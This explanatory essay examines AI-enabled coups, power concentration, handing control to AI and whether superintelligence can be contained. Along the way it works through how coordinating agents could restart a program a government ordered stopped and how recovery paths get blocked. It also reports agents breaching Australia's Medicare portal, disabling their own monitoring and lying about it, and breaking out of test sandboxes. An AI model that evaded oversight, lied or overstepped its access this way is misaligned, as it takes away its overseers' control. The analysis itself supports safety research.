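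Speed would be a problem even if everyone had the same AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Courts and legislatures can't easily speed up to match, and elections held every four years would do little to stop a four-month takeover that happened between them.

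### What pushes the other way

Rival developers are the most obvious check on a small group trying to take power. If several companies have equally good AI, a government can use one company's system to inspect another's. Cotra would like this but doubts that anyone could arrange it. Keeping the companies evenly matched also makes them compete harder, which leaves each less time to make its AI safe.

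Davidson and colleagues note that less wealthy groups can often match a leading model one or two years later, because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Theft of model weights could shorten the delay. If capabilities spread widely, more people would have access to dangerous ones, but it would also be hard for any one group to keep exclusive access. How much this limits a group's power depends on what it can do before others catch up. A year's lead matters little at today's pace but could be decisive in the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe.

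Physical constraints would also slow plotters down, since new weapons need experiments, materials and factories. AI might surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses them at everything, which would give others time to react. Chan and colleagues expect that more capable AI could make the world more stable where better technology favours the defender.

States can cancel companies' contracts, seize their equipment and arrest their executives. They are also far larger. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* puts every company's share of world GDP below 1%, and every country's at no more than a quarter. But Cotra worries that police and armies will come to need AI to defend against other AI. If one company's AI were far better than the rest, police and armies would have to buy it from that company, and might end up relying on Claude, for example, to protect them from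 other copies of Claude.

State power does not protect against a plot by the head of government. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch thinks it much more likely that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies. The executive branch could then decide what the AI is loyal to.

### How likely is it?

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus. The article tries to estimate the probability of the various routes, and gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

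This figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would halve the figure, putting the chance of this outcome by these routes at about 11.5%. The figure isn't an estimate of the risk of a national coup, since a group could seize one country without controlling humanity's future.

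Most of this risk involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%. The main reason, according to nonplus, is that a company would have to get past its own government, which could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

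The second half of that reason is stronger than the first. A government can stop a company as long as its police, army and power stations don't depend on that company's AI, but it may not notice the danger in advance. Chan and colleagues report that existing disclosure rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. Davidson and colleagues add that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests, so even an inspection might not reveal how capable it was.

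All these numbers rest heavily on personal judgement. According to nonplus, they have wide ranges and combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can help someone be consistent, but it doesn't add evidence. Small disagreements can also grow quickly when an estimate has several steps. For example, if a hypothetical route had five steps that all had to succeed, a 70% chance at each step would give the whole route a 17% chance. At 60% per step this would fall to 8%, and at 80% it would rise to 33%. The estimates can't be checked against history, because no group has ever controlled humanity's future. The reasons for ranking one route above another are probably more useful than the 23%.

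Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Davidson and colleagues mention that a company with a lasting monopoly on the best AI could grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of the country, without breaking any law. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that gradual changes could also lead to extreme concentration. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from much the same premise as the argument about coups, that institutions have served people because they needed people to take part. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this could leave all of humanity, including the people at the top, with no influence.

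### Countermeasures

Davidson and colleagues believe that countermeasures could make the risk of AI-enabled coups very low if work on them starts early. They want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and they want systems that do AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties. They recommend that independent teams audit the models, training data and code. They also want companies to protect their models against their own senior executives, whereas ordinary security mostly aims to stop outsiders.

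They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They also want legislatures to have their own technical experts rather than rely on the executive's. They think governments should avoid merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary. Hadshar also wants several branches of government to have access to the best AI.

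Cotra also suggests requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules. The sales rule would directly prevent exclusive access, but it could force a company to release a model it had held back for good reasons.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader powerful enough to stage a coup could first remove many of the safeguards against it. But they argue that no leader could remove some safeguards alone, such as contract terms that a supplier enforces technically. They also expect that some leaders would only think of seizing power if they saw a clear opportunity. Nobody knows yet who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to support limits on everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that agreements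 to share power are only feasible before AI progress accelerates.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department gives some reason for doubt, because the company had no technical way to enforce its two prohibitions. The dispute also exposed a conflict between two of the aims. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a secret loyalty in one company's models, but it also lets the government replace a supplier that refuses to help with something dangerous.

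### Why dividing power may not be enough

Dividing AI capabilities among many holders helps only if no group of them can disable every means of recovery. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, examine this problem in a small model worked out by hand. In the model, a civilian government has lawfully stopped a dangerous AI program, and five AI agents run the infrastructure around it. No agent can restart the program alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups, counting single agents as groups, can.

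A program that the government has ordered stopped can run again without any agent breaking its own rules. In the simplest case, a scheduling agent classes the program as critical and makes a standby copy. The government's order covers only the copies that existed when it was given, so a continuity agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, can start the new one. In another case, a planning agent classes the program as critical, and a cyber-defence agent flags the official who gave the order as unauthorised. This voids the order, and the continuity agent restarts the original program.

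Sahoo and Shenk show that a group of agents in this model can do exactly what one agent with all their permissions could do. Splitting up the permissions therefore gives no protection by itself, but it can help if the rules also depend on who is acting, for example if an agent can't use a condition it created. The same problem arises with the model's four emergency powers, each approved by a different office. No single power is enough to defeat the government's order, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are, and offices that reviewed only their own power would miss this.

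To keep an AI running, plotters must block every recovery path the government could use to stop it. Each path is a set of parts that must all work, so disabling any one part blocks the path. Finding the smallest set of parts that includes at least one from every path is what mathematicians call the *hitting-set problem*. In symbols, if a coalition *C* can disable the parts *H*(*C*), it can ensure that the government cannot stop the AI when *H*(*C*) ∩ *Pᵢ* ≠ ∅ for every recovery path *Pᵢ*.

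Suppose a government has three recovery paths:

| Recovery path | Parts that must all work |
| --- | --- |
| The cloud host halts the AI | Login service, host's control software |
| The maker withdraws the model | Login service, maker's key server |
| The grid company cuts the power | Emergency phone line, substation switch |

Disabling the login service prevents the cloud host and the maker from stopping the AI, but the grid company can still cut the power. No part appears in all three rows, so plotters would have to disable at least two. Disabling the login service and the phone line would be enough.

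Small design changes can alter the number of parts plotters have to disable. If the grid company's staff also need the login service to operate the switch, disabling that one service blocks all three paths, so three paths are little better than one. If the maker instead sets up its own login service, the paths share no parts, and plotters have to disable three.

It also matters who controls the parts. Suppose the original login service and the emergency phone line both run on models from the same AI company. Plotters would still have to disable two parts, but the head of that company could do it alone if the models were secretly loyal to that person. To be safe, a government therefore has to count the parties who would need to conspire, as well as the parts. Sahoo and Shenk similarly group agents by common origin, and they don't count a recovery path as independent if it shares a login system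 with the agents it is supposed to stop.

Defenders can apply the same mathematics to the plotters' routes. Sahoo and Shenk define the *interdiction number* as the smallest number of elements whose removal would block every route. In their five-agent model, this number is one because every route needs the continuity agent. Restricting that agent's power to restart programs would block every route, but it would also prevent some legitimate restarts.

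The model is tiny and its agents don't learn or plan, so it shows what a design allows but not how likely anyone is to exploit it. Real infrastructure also has undocumented recovery paths, such as an engineer who knows which cable to cut, and replacing that engineer with AI would remove that path.

Plotters also need an AI that is actually loyal to them. Davidson and colleagues point out that an AI with its own aims might pretend to be loyal, help the plotters stage a coup, and later take power from them.

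## Could people control such a system at all?

Anyone who plans to use a superintelligence, whether to seize power or to stop others from seizing it, assumes that somebody could direct it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks nobody could. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that AI gives people power while it is a tool, but that more autonomous AI will increasingly "absorb" their power. As the newsletter Import AI puts it, people could survive the arrival of such systems but unintentionally disempower themselves.

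If Aguirre is right, a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The race would determine only who released the system, and the winner would not control it for long, if at all.

### Five requirements for control

Aguirre defines "meaningful human control" by five properties. In the invented example of the power grid, they would look like this:

- Comprehensibility: the operator can find out why the AI keeps cutting off the same town.
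- Goal modification: the maker can change what the AI is trying to achieve, for instance so that it shares cuts fairly.
- Behavioural boundaries: the AI stays within fixed limits, such as never cutting off a hospital.
- Decision override: staff can restore the town's power against the AI's judgement.
- Emergency shutdown: somebody can turn the AI off.

This test is stricter than Chin and colleagues' definition of control, under which people have control if they can reliably reach their goals. Read literally, it may be too strict. Today's leading models are all black boxes, so the first property is already largely missing, yet their makers can still retrain them and switch them off. It seems more useful to treat the five properties as separate abilities that people could lose at different times.

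### Would a superintelligence resist?

Aguirre first argues that control is adversarial. In his view, people would be in conflict with a system faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and whatever constraints they initially placed on it would not hold.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates an old argument, which it credits to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, for why an AI would come into conflict with people who can stop it. Suppose an AI puts a value of 100 on finishing its task and 0 on being stopped, and there is a 5% chance that people will stop it. Its expected value is 95. Halving the chance of being stopped raises this to 97.5, whatever the task is. The AI therefore has a reason to weaken people's veto even if it bears them no ill will.

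The argument holds only if the AI's goal doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto, and the AI sees nothing to learn from being overruled. An AI that took an objection as evidence that it had misunderstood its instructions would have a reason to keep the veto working. Wanting people to do well isn't enough by itself, according to *The Veto Variable*, because an AI can make a veto less likely without harming anyone. For example, the grid's staff might keep their red button but never see a good reason to press it.

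Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls corrigibility paradoxical for a superintelligence, which would have to accept constraints it could overcome. Relying on the AI to value those constraints only restates the alignment problem. The paper allows that a very capable agent might choose to remain correctable because it would govern better if people trusted it. That could happen, but people would then depend on the agent never changing its mind.

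The first argument is therefore strong if training fails to make the AI corrigible. Even then, "whatever constraints they started with" goes too far, because intelligence doesn't help against some constraints, such as a fuse. People who set up the system in advance have some choice about which constraints it faces. But a system that can do very little is also much less useful, so its owners will want to let it do more.

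### Would obedience be enough?

The second argument supposes that alignment has succeeded, so the AI wants to do what people ask. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time fifty times more slowly than the rest of the company. Almost a year passes for the staff between the executive's weekly meetings. The staff may be perfectly loyal, but they have to make nearly every decision alone, and the executive can read only a tiny part of what they produce. Aguirre argues that control becomes either impossible or meaningless, since the human approves things without really judging them.

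The analogy works for speed, but it shows less about control than it seems to. Boards of directors already control companies whose daily decisions they never see. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that people needn't approve every action a system takes. They can limit its permissions, monitor it automatically and rehearse their response to failures. But they do need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity.

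A slow chief executive could get that information by hiring auditors who work at the company's speed. For a superintelligence, the auditors would have to be other AI systems, which people would have to trust. Trusting them may be easier than trusting the superintelligence, because an auditor needs fewer powers. But if the same developer made both the auditors and the superintelligence, they may share faults.

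### The pressure to give control away

Aguirre's third argument is about the conditions in which companies build AI. Competitors push each other to move quickly, customers save money by delegating more to AI, and a sufficiently capable system might spread to new machines on its own. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" describing the same pressure. Whatever an organisation's original goal, roon says, it ends up bringing about more powerful AI faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

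This argument has the most evidence of the three but is the furthest from showing that control is impossible, because laws and agreements can change what companies do. Aguirre accepts that a controlled superintelligence might be feasible in theory if developers verified its design mathematically and expanded its abilities gradually. That would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities, so his conclusion applies to the industry's current path.

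The wider argument that AI is likely to take power from humanity also has gaps. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales finds that more work is needed to show that radical disempowerment is likely, partly because the argument assumes extreme growth in AI's power, which is speculative.

### The halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes a stronger case with a mathematical proof. It models a superintelligence as a program *R* that takes in data *D* about the world and acts on the result. To contain it, people would need a checker, *Harm*(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and always correctly determines whether running *R* on *D* will harm anyone. They would run *R* only when the answer was no.

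The proof relies on a result that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church established in the 1930s. No procedure can take every possible program and input and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This is the *halting problem*. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve it:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
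3. *HaltHarm* reaches its harmful step only if *T* stops. It therefore harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. Give *HaltHarm* to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether *T* halts.
5. No procedure can do that for every *T* and *I*, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

In symbols, *Harm*(*HaltHarm*, (*T*, *I*)) is true if and only if *T* halts on *I*. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could simulate any other program and take at least one harmful action.

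The proof is correct, but it only rules out a checker that works for every possible program. People can still know a great deal about a particular program. For example, Turing's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a program that only adds up ten numbers will stop.

The *busy beaver* problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard containment would be, now illustrates this limit. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple machine. In 2016 nobody knew the answer for programs with five states, because about 40 of them behaved so irregularly that nobody could prove they would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, even though people have solved it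 completely for five states.

The definition of containment is also demanding, because the checker must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that stops all harmful programs by blocking anything it can't prove safe, though it would also block many harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They note that engineers already use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, in areas such as train scheduling. They argue that it can't help here because a superintelligence would have to use a general-purpose programming language and take in the state of the whole world to address problems such as epidemics and poverty. That may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't support. A program can be predictable even if it is written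 in a language that can express every program.

The harder obstacle is that nobody knows how to write "doesn't harm people" in a form that a proof could use. A trained model also consists of billions of numbers that no engineer chose one by one. Verifying a small program around the model is probably more realistic. On the grid, a short program between the AI and the switches could reject any command to cut off a hospital, and engineers wouldn't need to understand the AI to prove that the program always does so. The proof wouldn't cover other ways the AI could cause the same harm, such as giving the staff bad advice.

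Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people manage without guarantees in ordinary life. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but people still use smartphones. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence. Most of the dispute is about whether that doubt is justified, which computability theory can't settle.

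### Capability and power

The opposing view centers on limits around an AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform society over decades.

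Narayanan and Kapoor split the idea of intelligence into *capability*, or what a system can do, and *power*, or how far it can affect the world (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For example, an AI that forecasts electricity demand better than any human has no power over the grid until somebody connects it to the switches. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capability brings power. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

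*AI as Normal Technology* lists several methods of control, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and formal verification. Two others come from ordinary engineering. *Least privilege* means giving a system only the permissions its job requires, and a *circuit breaker* cuts the system off automatically when something abnormal happens. None of these methods requires a person to approve each action or understand the model's reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

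Kapoor and Narayanan have since put more emphasis on rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want societies to get better at withstanding harm as well as at aligning models.

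They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. If that weakness lasts, people will have longer to put limits in place, but it may not, since agents have improved very quickly at checkable work, including major problems in mathematics.

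Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they don't know what comes after it. Their argument supports the claim that people could control very capable AI that arrives gradually, but they don't answer Aguirre's point about a system that far outperforms people at almost everything. A reply on LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts several of their points about slow adoption but argues that they understate how far AI could change what it means to be human.

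A more capable system can also gain power without rebelling, because its owners have good reasons to let it control more equipment. Least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions it needs, protects people only if the owners keep refusing permissions that would save them money and the system stays within the permissions it has.

### OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026

Some AI agents exceeded their permissions in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

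OpenAI could stop its agent and Australia could close its portal, but the Australian government went about three months without knowing of the breach. A legal power to act is of little use to a government that learns of a breach so late, and stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and "rollbacks", which restore a system to an earlier state, may fail when agents take irreversible actions.

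By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That total includes only cases the company noticed and decided to publish. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also mentions a hack in July by hundreds of "rogue" OpenAI test agents.

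On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents had pursued their work too hard, but that it had no satisfying explanation. In Aguirre's terms, OpenAI lacked comprehensibility but still had the power to modify its agents or shut them down. The agents' behaviour resembles what *The Veto Variable* predicts, since they reduced oversight with no evident wish to do harm. But it isn't clear that they were protecting a goal, and they may have misread their instructions.

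The word "rogue" can mislead. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that panic about "rogue synthetic minds" misdirects public concern and derails regulation. One could equally describe the Medicare incident as a company's software breaking into a government system, which makes it clearer whom to hold responsible but doesn't help predict what the next agent will do.

Developers also publish ratings of how dangerous their own models are. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In tests inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for trying out software, the model used things from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier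 Mythos 5.

That is a large improvement, and it suggests that training can make agents respect limits much more often. But the company that rated the risk also sells the model. The result is also weaker evidence if the model may have guessed it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

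### Handing over control on purpose

Some people think humanity should eventually let AI take charge, a view their critics call *handoverism*. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an AI developer at a large laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. The developer would have preferred a different outcome but considered this one "still much better" than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. The estimate is one writer's impression, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay.

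Supporters of letting AI make decisions argue that if it can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that they compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer.

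The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *Against Against Handover*, which Teslo quotes. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This is the most sweeping of several versions of handover. Parekh (2026) lists five in *AI*, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". A night-watchman state is an old term for one that keeps the peace and otherwise leaves people alone, so some versions would probably leave people many more decisions than others.

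A few writers would accept human extinction if something better followed. Teslo cites Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans "a bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Elon Musk has used the same image. But Teslo says most people in these circles want humanity to survive.

The case for handover, including Alexander's request, makes sense only after people have established that the AI is fully aligned. Nobody knows how to establish this, and Teslo doubts that people ever could. Driverless cars are acceptable because a regulator can take them off the road if the statistics turn bad. The comparison with cars leaves this out, since an AI that arranges the whole world has no regulator above it.

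*On Controllability of AI* (2020) calls for an "undo" button in case putting AI in charge turns out badly. It also argues that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. If so, the button would work only as long as the AI allowed it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* draws a similar lesson from history. The exceptional powers of dictators in the Roman republic and of modern emergency governments were supposed to be temporary, but they tended to grow and become normal when the conditions that kept them in check weakened.

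Teslo also objects that most of humanity hasn't consented to any of this, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, worries about what people would lose even if the AI were kind. A friend of Zhou's set a world record for a computer-assisted run through *Pokémon Blue* by prompting Claude for a couple of days, though he had never run the game himself.

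Executives at OpenAI and Meta have publicly criticised the idea of a handover, in which humanity passes authority to superintelligent systems. They didn't name Anthropic, but Mills describes their remarks as aimed at it. Mills also reports that some Anthropic employees expect a handover and think it should happen in many cases. Dario Amodei has said that people will "really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases, but will also want to stay in charge of many decisions even where AI would decide better. Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. After Mills's article appeared, Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover. Mowshowitz finds this denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but Williams doesn't believe it and points to more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders.

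Part of this disagreement comes from treating delegation and handover as the same thing. A hospital that lets AI choose drug doses has delegated a decision and can take it back. Amodei's published remarks mostly concern this kind of delegation. A handover in Alexander's sense would also give up the power to take decisions back. Delegation can become hard to tell apart from handover if it lasts so long that none of the hospital's staff can calculate a dose.

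OpenAI has publicly taken the opposite side. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". In a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson and later adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he said that people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize this contrast.

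Mowshowitz doesn't want a handover either, but argues that no company has a workable alternative. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, proposes using well-aligned AI to monitor other AI systems and stay ahead of any that are misaligned. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. The only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover and is less bad than one is not to build superintelligent AI.

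Parekh rejects the assumption that one or two AI systems would be in charge. He expects billions of them, working for eight billion people.

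## Why do some expect AI spread through networks and devices to have no single controller?

The idea that AI will consist of many systems spread through society, rather than one that rules it, dates back to at least 2001. In June of that year, three panelists at the EXTRO-5 conference disagreed about how a machine with general intelligence would fit into society. The conference was held by the Extropy Institute, an American group that promoted using technology to extend human abilities. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, expected the machine to join a society-wide network of specialised aids. Marc Stiegler, a programmer and science-fiction writer, expected a mature web to absorb any single machine mind. Peter Voss, an AI developer, doubted that such a mind would accept a minor role, and asked which humans would control it if it merely obeyed.

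Voss raised two separate difficulties, and resolving one would not resolve the other, since a network strong enough to contain a machine mind may still have an owner. Sandberg's forecast now looks about half right. People use AI for specialised jobs throughout society, but much of that AI runs on a few general models from the same three companies.

### The global brain

The best-known version of this expectation is the *global brain*, the idea that people, computers and sensors linked by the internet form one distributed intelligence. Its precursors include Herbert Spencer's 19th-century comparison of society to an organism and H. G. Wells's 1930s proposal for a "world brain" of shared knowledge. In 1996, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded a research group on the subject.

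In *The Global Brain FAQ* (Principia Cybernetica Web, around 2000), Heylighen explains how the web could learn. If somebody visits two pages in quick succession, the link between them gets stronger, or a new link appears. Links that few people use fade away. A search program then starts from pages the user likes and follows the strongest links, so it can find a relevant page that contains none of the user's keywords. Users, rather than an editor, decide which pages belong together, mostly without knowing it, and Heylighen concludes that "no person, organization or computer is in control".

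His scheme was hard to put into practice because all the web's servers would have to agree on how to exchange this information. Heylighen thought it would be easier to build one huge database that tracked the browsing of millions of people, much as Google's did. But he thought this would fit poorly with the idea of a distributed brain and would probably be only a short-term solution. The centralized approach has now lasted more than twenty years. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider puts Google's share of search activity at about 92%. Heylighen also wanted each user's profile to stay on that user's computer, though he admitted that many firms already collected such information.

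The web became something like a collective memory, but with a few companies as intermediaries. Billions of people judge what is worth reading, and Google decides how to turn those judgements into a ranking.

### Does superhuman intelligence have to be distributed?

In 2012 Heylighen gave a more ambitious argument in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*. He was replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had analysed the possibility that AI would design ever more intelligent AI. Heylighen's argument amounts to this:

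1. Intelligence needs constant interaction with the world.
2. The interaction that superhuman intelligence would need is spread over people, sensors and machines.
3. Superhuman intelligence must therefore be distributed over them too.

If this is right, an AI kept in a laboratory would have too little to learn from, however fast it computed. Heylighen also expected that systems learning from stored data would remain passive.

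Developments in AI since 2012 count against the first premise, at least as he applied it. Large language models acquired most of their knowledge from stored text, without bodies or senses, and the strongest now outperform leading specialists in parts of mathematics. Developers also turned these passive systems into agents by training them further on tasks and connecting them to tools. Schneider mentions an early case in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out, by claiming to be visually impaired. A later example is the OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal in 2026.

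Heylighen could reply that the models got their experience second-hand, from text that records what billions of people learned by interacting with the world. He could also count an agent's trial and error as interaction. These replies support only a weaker premise, that intelligence depends on somebody interacting with the world at some point. His conclusion doesn't follow from that premise, because a company can copy the text onto its own disks, and an agent can practise on software tasks a million times inside one data centre.

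The conclusion also doesn't follow from the second premise, because experience gathered in many places can be collected in one place. The engineer K. Eric Drexler illustrates this with self-driving vehicles in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Each human driver has to learn from their own mistakes, but a developer can pool the driving experience of all its cars to train the software they share. The cars and their sensors may be spread across dozens of cities, but the learning happens wherever the company keeps its servers.

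### Distributed intelligence and distributed control

Even if superhuman intelligence had to be distributed, somebody might still control it. But in one sentence of his historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen concludes that no individual, organisation or machine controls the network, since its knowledge and intelligence are distributed over all its components.

That inference also assumes that nobody can control something whose intelligence has no centre. The human brain is a counterexample. Heylighen himself rejects the idea that a human-like agent inside the brain runs the body, calling it the homunculus fallacy. Yet an anaesthetist can make a person unconscious without finding a centre in the brain, and an employer can direct a person's work.

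An AI spread across many devices can still have a single controller, because manufacturers can often change their devices remotely. Suppose a million thermostats each run a small AI model and coordinate their heating among themselves, with no central server. If every thermostat installs any update that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, the manufacturer can change how all of them behave overnight. To show that nobody controls a distributed AI, one would have to examine its weights, compute, updates and other points of control, and find that no party holds enough of them to direct or stop the whole system.

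Heylighen argues that everyone controls the global brain together. He says in the FAQ that it would stop existing if people stopped using it, and compares it to a market, where firms supply what consumers collectively demand. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) likewise describes a distributed control system for society that works through the market.

A single shopper doesn't control a market in Chin and colleagues' sense, even though markets respond to what millions of people want without anyone giving orders. All the shoppers together could control it if they coordinated, though those with more money would have more influence. The collective off switch would also be hard to use. Heylighen expects people and countries inside the network to have such an advantage that the rest will have to join or be left behind, so few would be willing to leave.

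He accepts that the global brain, like a market, could have side effects that nobody wants. He proposes to address them through a supranational body that represents all users and can change the network's standards and algorithms. That seems reasonable, but it would reintroduce a point of control, because the people running the body would have far more influence than any ordinary user.

### Institutions and services

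The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks superintelligence without a single mind has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk in which he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things that people can't do alone. He also cited kaizen, a postwar Japanese approach to factory work. A carmaker can't teach every worker everything about making a car, so it has to guess which information will be most useful to each of them. Workers who received well-chosen information were better at improving their own step of the process.

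Weyl wants engineers to build AI as an extension of such relationships. He argues that AI separated from people is dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, and not very useful because it isn't part of how people produce things.

Weyl's examples don't fit Bostrom's definition of superintelligence very well. A carmaker is far better than any individual at making cars, but not at virtually everything. The examples also don't show that such systems lack a controller. A culture has none, but a corporation usually does, as Anthropic's founders illustrate. Weyl also says that censorship by the Chinese government makes it hard for online communities to establish what everybody knows, so one party can greatly affect a distributed intelligence.

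His claim about feedback is stronger, for the reason Davidson and colleagues give in their argument about coups. A ministry that gradually replaced its officials with AI would still be an institution, but it would have no one left who could resign in protest.

Drexler also started from organisations, where he thinks superhuman abilities already exist. In 2019 he proposed *comprehensive AI services*, rather than the single agent, pursuing its own goals and improving itself, that most writers on superintelligence then imagined. These services would be a growing collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a document, with limited resources and time. One service would develop new services. AI research could then accelerate as AI took over more of its steps, without any program having to rewrite itself.

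This arrangement may have some safety advantages. A translation system can use a vast knowledge of the world without pursuing any goal beyond the next translation. People could also use some systems to check others, and Drexler argued that collusion between them would be fragile. He expected competition to make people hand over quick tactical decisions to AI, for instance in battle. But he thought they would have little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate the AI's advice before acting on it.

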